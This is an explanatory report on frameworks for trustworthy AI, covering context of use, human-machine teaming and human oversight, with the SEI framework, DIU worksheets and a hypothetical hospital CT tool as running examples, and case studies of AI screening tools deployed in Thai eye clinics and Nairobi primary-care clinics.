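# Frameworks for Building Trustworthy AI around Context of Use, Human-Machine Teaming and Human Oversight

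## What are these frameworks, and what ideas do they rest on?

Human-centred frameworks for trustworthy AI guide developers in building AI systems around the people who will work with them. They cover who will use the system and where, how people and the machine will share the work, and who will watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. The simplest is the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) framework (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021), which has three parts: context of use, human-machine teaming and critical oversight. Defence agencies, standards bodies and university researchers have produced related methods. Nearly all of them borrow from human factors, or ergonomics, which is the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system.

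A fictional hospital installs a tool to flag possible bleeding on CT scans of the head. The tool marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist then reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool of this kind to illustrate its framework for human oversight. Details of the hospital's case are invented unless attributed to a named source.

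### Process frameworks and their neighbours

A process framework sets out what developers should do and in what stages. A long-standing example is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed and confirmed in 2025. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023) is an identical edition. A team that follows the standard carries out four linked activities: it describes the context of use, specifies what users require, produces a design and evaluates it from the users' point of view. Each activity produces an output, such as a set of user profiles, a prototype or a usability report. The team repeats the activities when an evaluation reveals a need that nobody had spotted.

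A companion standard, ISO 9241-220 (ISO, 2019), specifies a purpose, outcomes, activities and work products for every process. For the CT tool, one activity might be to sit with radiologists through a night shift, and the work product might be a written account of how they choose which scan to open next.

Lists of principles are more abstract. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written for the European Commission by the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, contain seven requirements. A developer can agree with all seven and still not know how to apply them. To help with this, the group produced a self-assessment checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), which it revised after a pilot of about five months. The group states in a disclaimer that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Developers can also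 fill in a checklist after the design is finished, when the answers can no longer change much.

Management standards apply to an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, the one for AI, covers areas such as policies, responsibilities and regular reviews, and an auditor can certify a company against it. Certification does not establish whether a radiologist on a night shift can understand a particular alert.

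A law creates duties, often specifying the result but not the method. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) examines the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which required developers to design high-risk systems so that people could "effectively oversee" them while in use. Article 14 of the Act contains the duty of human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework partly in response to it. They observe that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should involve.

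Finally, a technical test measures the system, for example the share of bleeds that the CT tool finds in a set of old scans and the number of false alarms. In the ISO vocabulary, as given in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, *verification* confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, while *validation* confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The CT tool could pass verification but fail validation, for instance because its alerts arrive after the radiologist has read the scan.

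These categories overlap. ISO 9241-210 is itself a standard, with a checklist for claims of conformance, although most of its content is process.

### Context of use, teaming and oversight

ISO defines context of use as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The environment includes technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational surroundings. Users include people who operate a system, rely on its output or maintain it. For the CT tool, they would include the radiologist, the surgeon who acts on the report and the technician who keeps the software running. Usability also depends on context. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a product is usable only by specified users, for specified goals, in a specified context. An interface that suits a young person downloading music on a phone may be wrong for someone retrieving company data on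 a handheld device.

Human-machine teaming means that people and a machine pursue the same goal, affect the same situation and coordinate their actions. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) place it on a scale of related terms. Human-machine interaction, in which a person works a machine through an interface, is at the low end. Human-machine collaboration adds shared goals, and teaming adds partnership. They use "human-autonomy teaming" for work with agents that have distinct roles and more independence. These definitions of collaboration and teaming differ only slightly, since both involve shared goals and interaction, and a developer could reasonably put the same product under either heading.

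The word "team" also expresses a goal. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) write that the US military wants intelligent machines to be partners to their operators as well as tools. They judged that systems at the time were "still largely tools and not true teammates".

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation must set it up deliberately by giving particular people the job, training them and giving them a place in its structure. They define success as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm.

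They also separate a *task layer* from an *oversight layer*. In their haemorrhage example, the task layer contains the AI tool, the radiologist or emergency clinician who uses it, and the hospital's protocols and image archive. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time. The layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who overrides the tool on one scan and then reports a pattern of similar errors is working in both layers. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

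### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness depends on the system properties that justify relying on it. *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of a US National Academies report on human-AI teams, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable, a definition it takes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004).

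Trust is an attitude, so it varies from person to person. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25 percent in the United States. Such findings are tentative, since American participants were the most positive in earlier research on attitudes to robots. Still, this variation makes it hard to treat trust as something engineers can build into a system. Konaev and colleagues found that defence research mostly tries to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and reliability. They consider those features necessary but not sufficient, and quote a 2017 report from the Center for Naval Analyses: "trust is not an innate trait of the system".

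The properties that matter for trustworthiness depend on the AI system's job. The National Academies committee noted that one effort to standardise evaluation criteria concentrated on the credibility of the information a system gives. The committee thought this focus suited some systems but was less suited to systems that, for example, schedule supplies or control access to a network.

The frameworks aim for *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Too little trust leads people to leave a capable machine unused, and too much leads them to rely on a poor one. But calibration has limits. The committee cites research in which it made no difference when the person's and the machine's performance were highly correlated. For example, a radiologist may know that the CT tool misses faint bleeds, but that knowledge doesn't help if the radiologist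 misses the same ones. It can also make sense to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important.

### What automation does to the people beside it

Much of the caution in these frameworks goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, in which a computer ran the process and a person stood by. Designers who see the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, but they still leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate. This leftover work is "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which the designers may have planned little support. The operator typically has to monitor the machine and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

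Operators need skill to take over, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only watched may have become a beginner again, and has to take over just when something unusual is wrong. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately doesn't have that time.

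Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Automatic alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they fail. More fundamentally, if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

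Bainbridge's argument rests on other people's studies, mostly of process control, and not all of it applies to every AI system. A safety officer who monitors a dashboard of error rates through months without incident is much closer to the operator Bainbridge describes than a radiologist who reads each scan is.

ISO has adopted the point about leftover tasks. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the ISO standard warns that automating whatever the technology can do, and giving users the rest, is "likely to result in an ineffective design". Bainbridge's remedies included regular practice, by hand or on a simulator, and machines that fail obviously. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

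*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human-factors engineers also tend to treat human variability as a liability, to be managed through training, procedures, design and automation. Yet few of those solutions would work if people did not adapt. On this view, a framework that only tries to stop the radiologist making mistakes would miss part of what the radiologist contributes.

Researchers now describe the operator's missing picture as a loss of *situation awareness*. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) gives the standard three-level definition: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the hospital, that might mean seeing that the tool has raised few flags this evening, understanding that a new scanner setting has impaired its detection, and expecting it to miss tonight's faint bleeds.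 The committee cites a meta-analysis with 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but that count leaves out any studies that tested for the link and did not find it.

In the same body of work, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used *misuse* for overreliance on automation and *disuse* for its neglect. As an example of misuse, Lee and See report that the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), notes that research has found both errors to be common. This matters for design because a remedy for one error can encourage the other.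 For example, repeated warnings about the CT tool's mistakes might stop the radiologist from accepting its output blindly but lead them to ignore correct flags.

Much misuse stems from *automation bias*, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. People with this bias favour the machine's suggestion "even in the face of contradictory information". For example, a radiologist might half-notice a bleed but move on because the system didn't flag it. Kahn and colleagues observe that the bias can lead even otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Their case studies cover incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences.

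### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three phrases describe where the human stands. The European expert group defined them in the passage of its guidelines on *Human Agency and Oversight*.

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this "is neither possible nor desirable". In the hospital, no diagnosis would go out until a radiologist had approved it.
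- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor it in operation. The tool might reorder the queue of scans by itself while the safety officer follows its error rates.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it. The hospital's management would hold this position if it could restrict the tool to certain patients or withdraw it.

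Usage varies, and "on the loop" needs particular care. The National Academies committee applies it to operations too fast or too large for people to manage by hand. It writes that nobody expects the human in such operations to catch an error before it happens. The human can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. For a tool that sorts scans, this arrangement could limit a run of mistakes but would not protect the first patient affected.

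CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study by Kahn and colleagues, concluded from its three case studies that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors". It still thought properly calibrated technical and human fail-safes offered the best chance of reducing the risks.

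## What does the Carnegie Mellon framework ask a development team to do?

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research centre that Carnegie Mellon University runs under contract for the US Department of Defense. SEI developed its framework in three documents. In *Designing Trustworthy AI* (2019), Carol Smith, an SEI researcher in human-machine interaction, described six qualities of a trustworthy system. In 2020, SEI published a checklist and agreement for teams to work through together. The white paper *Human-Centered AI* (Barmer and colleagues, June 2021) then organised the framework into its three parts.

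Two slide decks by SEI staff, Van Deusen and Dzombak's *Human-Centered AI* (2021, the same title as the white paper) and Smith's *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022), turn these documents into lists of questions. The framework had a military purpose from early on. SEI Podcasts (2020) presented it as a way to build systems that "augment warfighters", although most of the questions would apply equally well to a hospital.

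SEI's three "pillars" of AI engineering are human-centred AI, scalable AI, and robust and secure AI. Testing and evaluation belong to the robust and secure pillar, so a team that follows only the human-centred pillar will find little about measuring a model's accuracy.

Van Deusen and Dzombak use a database of 74 AI incidents to show why the framework is needed. They group the causes into failures of specification, robustness and assurance. In a specification failure, the system's behaviour does not match what its designer or operator intended. In a robustness failure, the system's surroundings or inputs make it unsafe. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system in operation. Higher accuracy on test data would not by itself prevent a specification or assurance failure.

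### Understanding the context and noticing when it changes

Van Deusen and Dzombak have a team start with seven questions. The team asks what problem it is solving and for whom, what would help those people, and what improvements they expect. It also asks what a machine might do better or faster, what happens if nobody uses the AI system, and what the project will leave alone.

The question about not using the system is the most likely to stop a project. If the hospital's radiologists already open every urgent head scan within ten minutes, a tool that moves suspected bleeds up the queue would save very little time, and the hospital might do better to pay for a second reader at night. Smith also asks whether the problem suits AI at all and how the team will know that things have improved. To answer the second question, the hospital has to measure its current delays and missed bleeds before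 it installs anything.

According to the white paper, designers and systems should also "sense changes over time". Smith names three sources of complexity: the environment, what the people can do and what the AI can do. All three can shift after launch. The hospital might buy a new scanner, hire less experienced night staff or receive a software update from the vendor. Smith restates the white paper's questions as how the people and the AI will learn that the context has shifted, stay clear about what the operation is for, and adapt.

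These are good questions, and teams that study users only once, before the design starts, can easily miss them. Smith also recommends continuous monitoring for bias, brittleness and distribution shift, where the data in use no longer resemble the data the model learned from. The deck does not specify how often to check, or how large a shift should make the hospital switch the tool off, so the team has to make these harder decisions itself. ISO 9241-210 is more definite about the initial study, since each of its activities has an output.

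### Designing the team of people and machine

For human-machine teaming, Van Deusen and Dzombak tell developers to focus on what users need, agree on a set of ethics and make the AI "interpretable, understandable, verifiable". Users should be able to see the reasons for a recommendation, look up the details and find out where the data came from. To show where the data came from, Van Deusen and Dzombak recommend datasheets, a format by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in which a dataset's creators record why they assembled it, what it contains and how they collected it. For example, a radiologist could learn from a datasheet that the training scans included no children.

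Smith borrows two tests of a good machine teammate from the human-factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods: how observable its behaviour is, and how easily people can direct it, "even (or especially) during busy, novel episodes". The condition about busy periods makes the tests much harder to pass, because a control that takes four clicks may be fine in a demonstration but useless when three trauma patients arrive at once.

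Nancy Leveson, who studied the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, gives a similar design rule. It should be easy to reach or maintain a safe state, and hard to take actions that can lead to an unsafe one. In the CT tool, a radiologist should need one click to return a scan to the urgent list, but several to remove an alert permanently.

Smith also breaks joint work into steps. In one scenario, a semi-autonomous vehicle avoids an obstruction in the road, and the steps include identifying, instructing, handing off, explaining and learning. An event or a request starts a joint activity, the parties communicate, negotiate and coordinate, and something then closes it. A team diagramming these steps for the CT tool would have to decide what closes an alert. It might close when the radiologist dismisses it or when the report goes out.

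Smith lists things that people still do better than AI, to help a team divide the work between them. These include judgement, recognising bias, responding to change and taking context into account. The list dates from 2022, and AI has improved a great deal since, so a team should test the list against its own system. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has a more detailed method that uses interviews to produce written requirements.

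Being open about a system's limitations may not be enough to give people calibrated trust. Smith advises developers to be open and expects calibrated trust to follow, but also describes trust, in the same deck, as changing with experience and the current context. A radiologist who has seen the tool get 200 scans right may pay little attention to a printed warning about faint bleeds, so a team would still need to check how people behave.

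### What "critical oversight" means here

SEI uses *oversight* more broadly than Gaube and colleagues, who use it to mean the assigned work of monitoring a system and stepping in. In the SEI framework, critical oversight also includes the developers' scrutiny of their own project, and it starts before there is a system to monitor. Van Deusen and Dzombak include ethics, user research and the 2020 checklist under critical oversight.

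The white paper divides critical oversight into "methods, mechanisms, and mindsets". Most of the advice in the decks fits these categories, although the decks don't sort it this way. The methods include user research and an exercise in which the team imagines how somebody might abuse the system. The mechanisms include the checklist and the agreed set of ethics. The mindset is a willingness to speculate about harm and to have uncomfortable conversations.

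Both decks suggest starting those conversations with questions such as what the team values, who could be hurt and how the team will track its progress. Smith adds "What lines won't our AI cross?" and a question from the researcher Pratyusha Kalluri about how the system shifts power. At the hospital, asking that last question might reveal a plan to use the tool's output to rank radiologists by speed.

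Smith's questions about failures are more practical. They cover who can report a problem and to whom, whether someone can turn the system off, who is told if that happens, and what happens next. Most of the answers are names and phone numbers, so it is easy to check whether a team has them. A team can also find a defect this way without writing any code, for example if nobody at the hospital knows who may disable the CT tool at 3 a.m.

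The framework called for teams to arrange oversight, but SEI acknowledged that developers still needed guidelines and heuristics for how much oversight a system requires. Van Deusen and Dzombak list this among the difficulties they take from the white paper.

### The six qualities

The 2019 qualities are accountable, de-risked, respectful, secure, honest and usable. In the later deck, Smith groups them under four headings and replaces "de-risked" with "cognizant of speculative risks and benefits". The newer wording is more modest and more realistic, because a team can know about a risk without removing it.

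To be *accountable*, a system must leave people in ultimate control, able to monitor and limit the risk. People must also make the final decision on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life, health or reputation. Under *risks and benefits*, the team must look for the full range of uses, including harmful and malicious ones, and plan for unwanted consequences.

*Respectful and secure* systems collect only the data they need, work reliably and have security measures that users can understand. Smith includes equity, accessibility, diversity and inclusion among the values they should respect. *Honest and usable* systems identify themselves as AI and make their limits clear, especially in unfamiliar situations. Developers should also be open about any bias they introduce on purpose. Smith argues that every system has some bias, that bias can be useful, and that "complete objectivity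 is misleading". For example, a CT tool that deliberately flags too many scans in order to miss fewer bleeds has a useful bias.

The framework's most concrete requirement concerns accountability. When a system makes a significant decision, people must be able to get an explanation, override it, appeal against it and reverse it. For example, if the hospital lets the CT tool reorder the queue and it moves a patient from second place to fifteenth, people must be able to find out why and move the patient back.

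- For an explanation, the radiologist could open the scan and see that the tool found no suspect region and gave a low probability of haemorrhage.
- An override would let the radiologist put the scan back in second place.
- An appeal could come from somebody who does not operate the tool, such as an emergency doctor who thinks the patient is getting worse and wants a person to look now.
- Reversal is harder. The hospital can restore the old order of the queue, but it can't give back forty minutes to a patient who was bleeding.

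So developers cannot always meet the demand by adding a button. The sensible reading is that the machine should not make irreversible decisions alone. The hospital might let the tool move scans up the queue but never down, although a scan can still fall back when others move ahead of it.

A team also has to judge which decisions are significant. Smith's list of life, health and reputation helps in an office, where most software decisions affect none of them. In a hospital, nearly everything affects health, so the list gives little guidance on which of the tool's hundreds of daily outputs people need to be able to appeal.

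### From five principles to three worksheets

The SEI framework depends on a team having an agreed set of ethics, and Van Deusen and Dzombak give the Defense Department's as an example. The department adopted its five ethical principles in February 2020. ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering* reported that the human-centred pillar is meant to keep AI in line with the ethical principles of the department and other agencies.

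- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and they remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and how developers built it, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them.
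- **Governable:** people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* says the principles have advanced the department's thinking but are not enough to put responsible AI into practice, from development to operations.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which awards prototype contracts to technology companies, tried to fill that gap with *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice*, which it released on 15 November 2021. Jared Dunnmon, Bryce Goodman and Peter Kirechu wrote the guidelines with Smith and Van Deusen of SEI. A DIU spokesperson called them "highly prescriptive and rooted in action", according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021).

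The guidelines have three phases, each with a flow chart and a worksheet. According to MeriTalk, officials and contractors conceive and design a system for a given problem during planning, write and evaluate the code in repeated rounds during development, and use the system on the real problem during deployment. In every phase, they use the worksheet to consider who might be harmed and how. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* says the report also applied the guidelines to two projects, one on healthcare and one on countering foreign malign influence.

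Accounts differ on whether the guidelines are compulsory. IAPP's *US Department of Defense*, a resource page from a privacy professionals' association, describes them as a requirement for outside developers who build AI for the military. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that DIU aimed them at its own programmes and hoped others would adopt them. DIU later explained that no law requires the guidelines but a contract can, which partly reconciles the two accounts. The usual evidence of compliance is a completed worksheet that DIU has accepted.

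Eleven vendors piloted the worksheets in 2022. According to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), some vendors' first answers were too short to assess. DIU estimated that an acceptable worksheet takes two to six hours to complete, or 6 to 18 hours for all three, though the time varies widely with risk. Answers had to be long for questions about possible harms but could be brief for a question about metrics.

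Besides the vendors' hours, each project took the time of a DIU programme manager, a technical expert and a dedicated support team of technical and ethical specialists. DIU considered this expertise integral to the results, and few hospitals or small companies could match it. DIU also could not quickly sort projects by risk beforehand, because its risk assessment was part of the planning worksheet.

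One vendor did not want to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. DIU resolved the vendor's concerns by promising confidentiality and explaining that it wanted a description of the vendor's metrics, not the source code.

Deployment was the weakest stage. In many cases the department had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a vendor's system, so it relied on vendors to monitor themselves. Its customers rarely set money aside for monitoring. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defence establishment had yet audited an AI system in use. A deployment worksheet with all the right questions about monitoring can still achieve little if nobody has the budget to do it.

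DIU also observed that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, but this may only mean that well-run companies do both well. The review gives no figures for the correlation, and DIU was assessing its own guidelines without a comparison group. The complaints are more persuasive than the praise because DIU had little reason to exaggerate them.

### Does the Defense Department still use them?

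Much of the DIU guidelines' content went into a larger successor, the Department of Defense's Responsible AI Toolkit. According to the department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the toolkit builds on the DIU guidelines and worksheets, the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and an engineering standard on ethics. The department calls the toolkit the "cornerstone" of its 2022 plan for responsible AI, which contains 64 lines of effort. The Software Engineering Institute's *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023) describes a study of use cases and risks that the institute's staff planned with the Pentagon's responsible AI team.

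The five principles also remain official. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) still describes Responsible AI as the department's approach and its way of implementing the principles. It is unclear whether project teams still fill in the original DIU worksheets.

However, the department has changed what it means by "responsible". In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. GAO reports that under this strategy, Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and treating a model's objectivity as a primary criterion for buying it. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy's section on Responsible AI rejects "utopian idealism" and bars models with "ideological 'tuning'". The strategy also orders officials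 to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. In October the Pentagon's contracting policy office followed up with guidance to acquisition leaders on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The January changes are in tension with parts of the SEI framework. If a vendor answers "What lines won't our AI cross?" by ruling out some lawful military use, that answer would conflict with the new contract language. Smith's list of values includes diversity and inclusion, which the strategy says have no place in the department. Smith's warning about objectivity is also hard to reconcile with a purchasing rule that rewards it, although Smith was writing mainly about data and design, while the strategy is about ideology. Most of the framework's practical demands are unaffected. A team can still build an override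 or name the person who can switch a system off.

Responsibility for the guidance has also moved. In August 2025 the department moved its Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads on Responsible AI, from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. In autumn 2026 it renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to use that term for AI. The new name does not alter existing regulations. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the office's website listed only two leaders, and that spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI programme.

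Official guidance also helps only if people follow it. GAO found that the office had problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that it define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of the forum that handles Responsible AI issues. According to Eisner's (2026) summary of GAO's findings in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the guidelines. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, so even a modest rate of neglect would affect many systems.

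### How well defined are the steps?

The documents differ in how much they specify for a development team. The table compares five elements by what the team does, what it produces, who is responsible and how the team can tell that the work is good enough.

| Element | What the team does | Output | Owner | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEI questions about context | Discusses them | None specified | None named | None |
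| SEI questions about failures | Decides who reports, who switches off and who hears about it | A list of names and actions | The answers supply one | None, but gaps are obvious |
| SEI demand on significant decisions | Builds explanation, override, appeal and reversal | Working functions | People take responsibility for critical decisions | Testable, once the team defines "significant" |
| DIU worksheets | Writes answers in each phase | A completed worksheet | Programme manager, with technical experts | DIU accepts the worksheet |
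| Responsible AI Toolkit | Writes and tracks "statements of concern" | A list with impact, likelihood and priority | Not settled by the list itself | Benchmarks that the team sets |

As SEI's staff present it, the framework is mostly questions. Van Deusen and Dzombak are also inconsistent about the order, listing teaming before oversight in one place and discussing oversight first in another. This may be harmless, since a team will probably return to all three parts several times. A more serious problem is that the framework doesn't assign anyone to answer the questions or set a standard for an acceptable answer. Two teams could discuss who might be hurt by the same CT tool, reach opposite conclusions, and both be following the framework correctly.

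The DIU worksheets set the order of the steps and leave a written record, but DIU counts the process as a success once the participants have raised and documented issues, even if they have not resolved them. A vendor could in principle write down that its model misses small bleeds, have the worksheet accepted and deliver the model unchanged.

There is still a good case for keeping the list light. Smith intends the checklist to prompt conversations and to bridge the gap between "do no harm" and the reality of a project. Van Deusen and Dzombak argue that agreed ethics counteract pressure from industry and give people explicit permission to question the implications of their work. This permission matters most to a junior engineer who has noticed a problem but does not want to be the one who delays the launch. A team can also hold the conversation in its first week, when the design is still easy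 to change.

Setting pass marks too early can do harm. DIU wanted vendors to share weaknesses without fearing legal or contractual consequences, and a company that thinks an honest answer will make it fail has a reason to be vague. A universal threshold would also be hard to write because, for example, an acceptable rate of missed bleeds has no equivalent in a system that schedules supplies.

These arguments support using a light checklist at the start of a project better than they support having nothing stricter later. Finding out whether checklists change what teams build requires studies of teams that use them. The Department of Defense toolkit suggests one way to combine a light start with stricter checks. A statement of concern can be as short as a sentence or two, but the team must then ask whether there is a way to assess each concern and each remedy, with "benchmarks of success and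 failure".

For the CT tool, "it may miss faint bleeds" would be an adequate entry in the first week. Before launch, the hospital would have to turn that entry into a test the tool could fail, such as a maximum share of missed bleeds in the hospital's own recent scans. A named radiologist would check that share each month and have the authority to withdraw the tool.

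## How does a team establish the context of use?

Before the hospital can set a maximum share of missed bleeds, it has to know how its radiologists work, including who reads head scans at 3 a.m., what screen they use, and how often phone calls interrupt them. The SEI questions prompt a team to find this out. ISO 9241-210 also connects the answers to the design.

### Four linked activities

One fact about the night shift shows how the standard's four activities fit together. In the first activity, describing the context of use, the team sits in on several nights and learns that a single radiologist covers every scan and takes about ten phone calls an hour. In the second, the team turns this into a user requirement that the radiologist be able to see any new alert after a call without reopening a scan. In the third, it designs a way to meet that requirement, perhaps a red mark that stays beside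 the patient's name in the worklist. In the fourth, radiologists try the prototype on old scans while a colleague phones them at intervals.

Suppose the team learns from this trial that an outside company reads some of the scans after midnight, using software that doesn't show the mark. Gaube and colleagues include outsourced readers, who may use different AI systems, in their description of a radiology department. The team has to return to the first activity because its list of users was incomplete. If it went through the activities only once, it would probably record a software defect and never ask what else the outside readers do differently.

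The Map function of the NIST risk framework covers much of the same ground as the first activity.

### Watching people work, and asking them about it

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also counts how people and machines share the work, and the range of situations that can arise, as context. It recommends field observation and interviews with practitioners. A team needs both because an interview can explain why a radiologist distrusts one of the scanners, while observation can uncover a habit that the radiologist no longer notices, such as keeping urgent patients on a paper list.

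Rare events are harder to study because an observer could spend a month in the reading room without seeing the image archive fail. The team therefore also has to ask about past incidents and rehearse a few. The committee wanted developers to keep searching for such events during development and after release.

The committee found three gaps in AI projects. Developers often did not follow best practice in human systems integration, the engineering practice of designing and testing a system together with its users. They did not commonly analyse the context of use. They also had little research or guidance on designing human-AI teams that cope with difficult conditions at the edge of the AI's abilities. The committee attributed the limited use of these methods largely to AI being developed in research settings and in industries such as consumer apps, where the methods were uncommon.

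These are an expert committee's judgements from 2022. The committee did not count projects, so its findings can't show how widespread the neglect was or whether it has lessened since. As a positive example, the committee cited a 2021 study by Singer and colleagues of successful machine-learning tools in healthcare, whose developers had consulted with users repeatedly throughout development. Because that study looked at successes, it can't show how many failed projects did the same.

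### An accurate model in Thai eye clinics

The committee's example of neglect was a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The model could identify signs of retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

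*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports how nurses at 11 clinics used the system. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to watch eye screenings and interview the nurses (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

They also recorded how the clinics had worked without the AI. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for an answer. Some sent worrying images by instant message to get a faster reply. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but not to grade its severity. Several also hoped the AI would back up their readings in front of doctors who dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one said. A developer who studied only the images would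 have missed this use of the AI.

Google's developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told the affected patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload every image. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

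Rejecting a blurred image and referring a patient whom nobody can assess are each sensible rules, but in a dim room they combined to send people on journeys they may not have needed. Without changing the model, the researchers revised the second rule so that eye specialists reviewed a rejected image alongside the patient's records before any referral.

The National Academies committee wrote that the system "proved unusable" in the clinics, which seems too harsh. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Accuracy also stayed high in Thailand's national screening programme, where *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients and measured 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease. The clinics' conditions mainly hurt the patients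 whose photographs never got a reading, and those patients are left out of accuracy figures for readable images. Google later licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand (MobiHealthNews, *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*).

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses a large language model to check the patient's record during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal, but they make the final decision.

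*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how much of the work went into fitting the tool to a visit. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, so Penda had to decide when. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Penda eventually ran the check each time a clinician moved on from a key field in the record.

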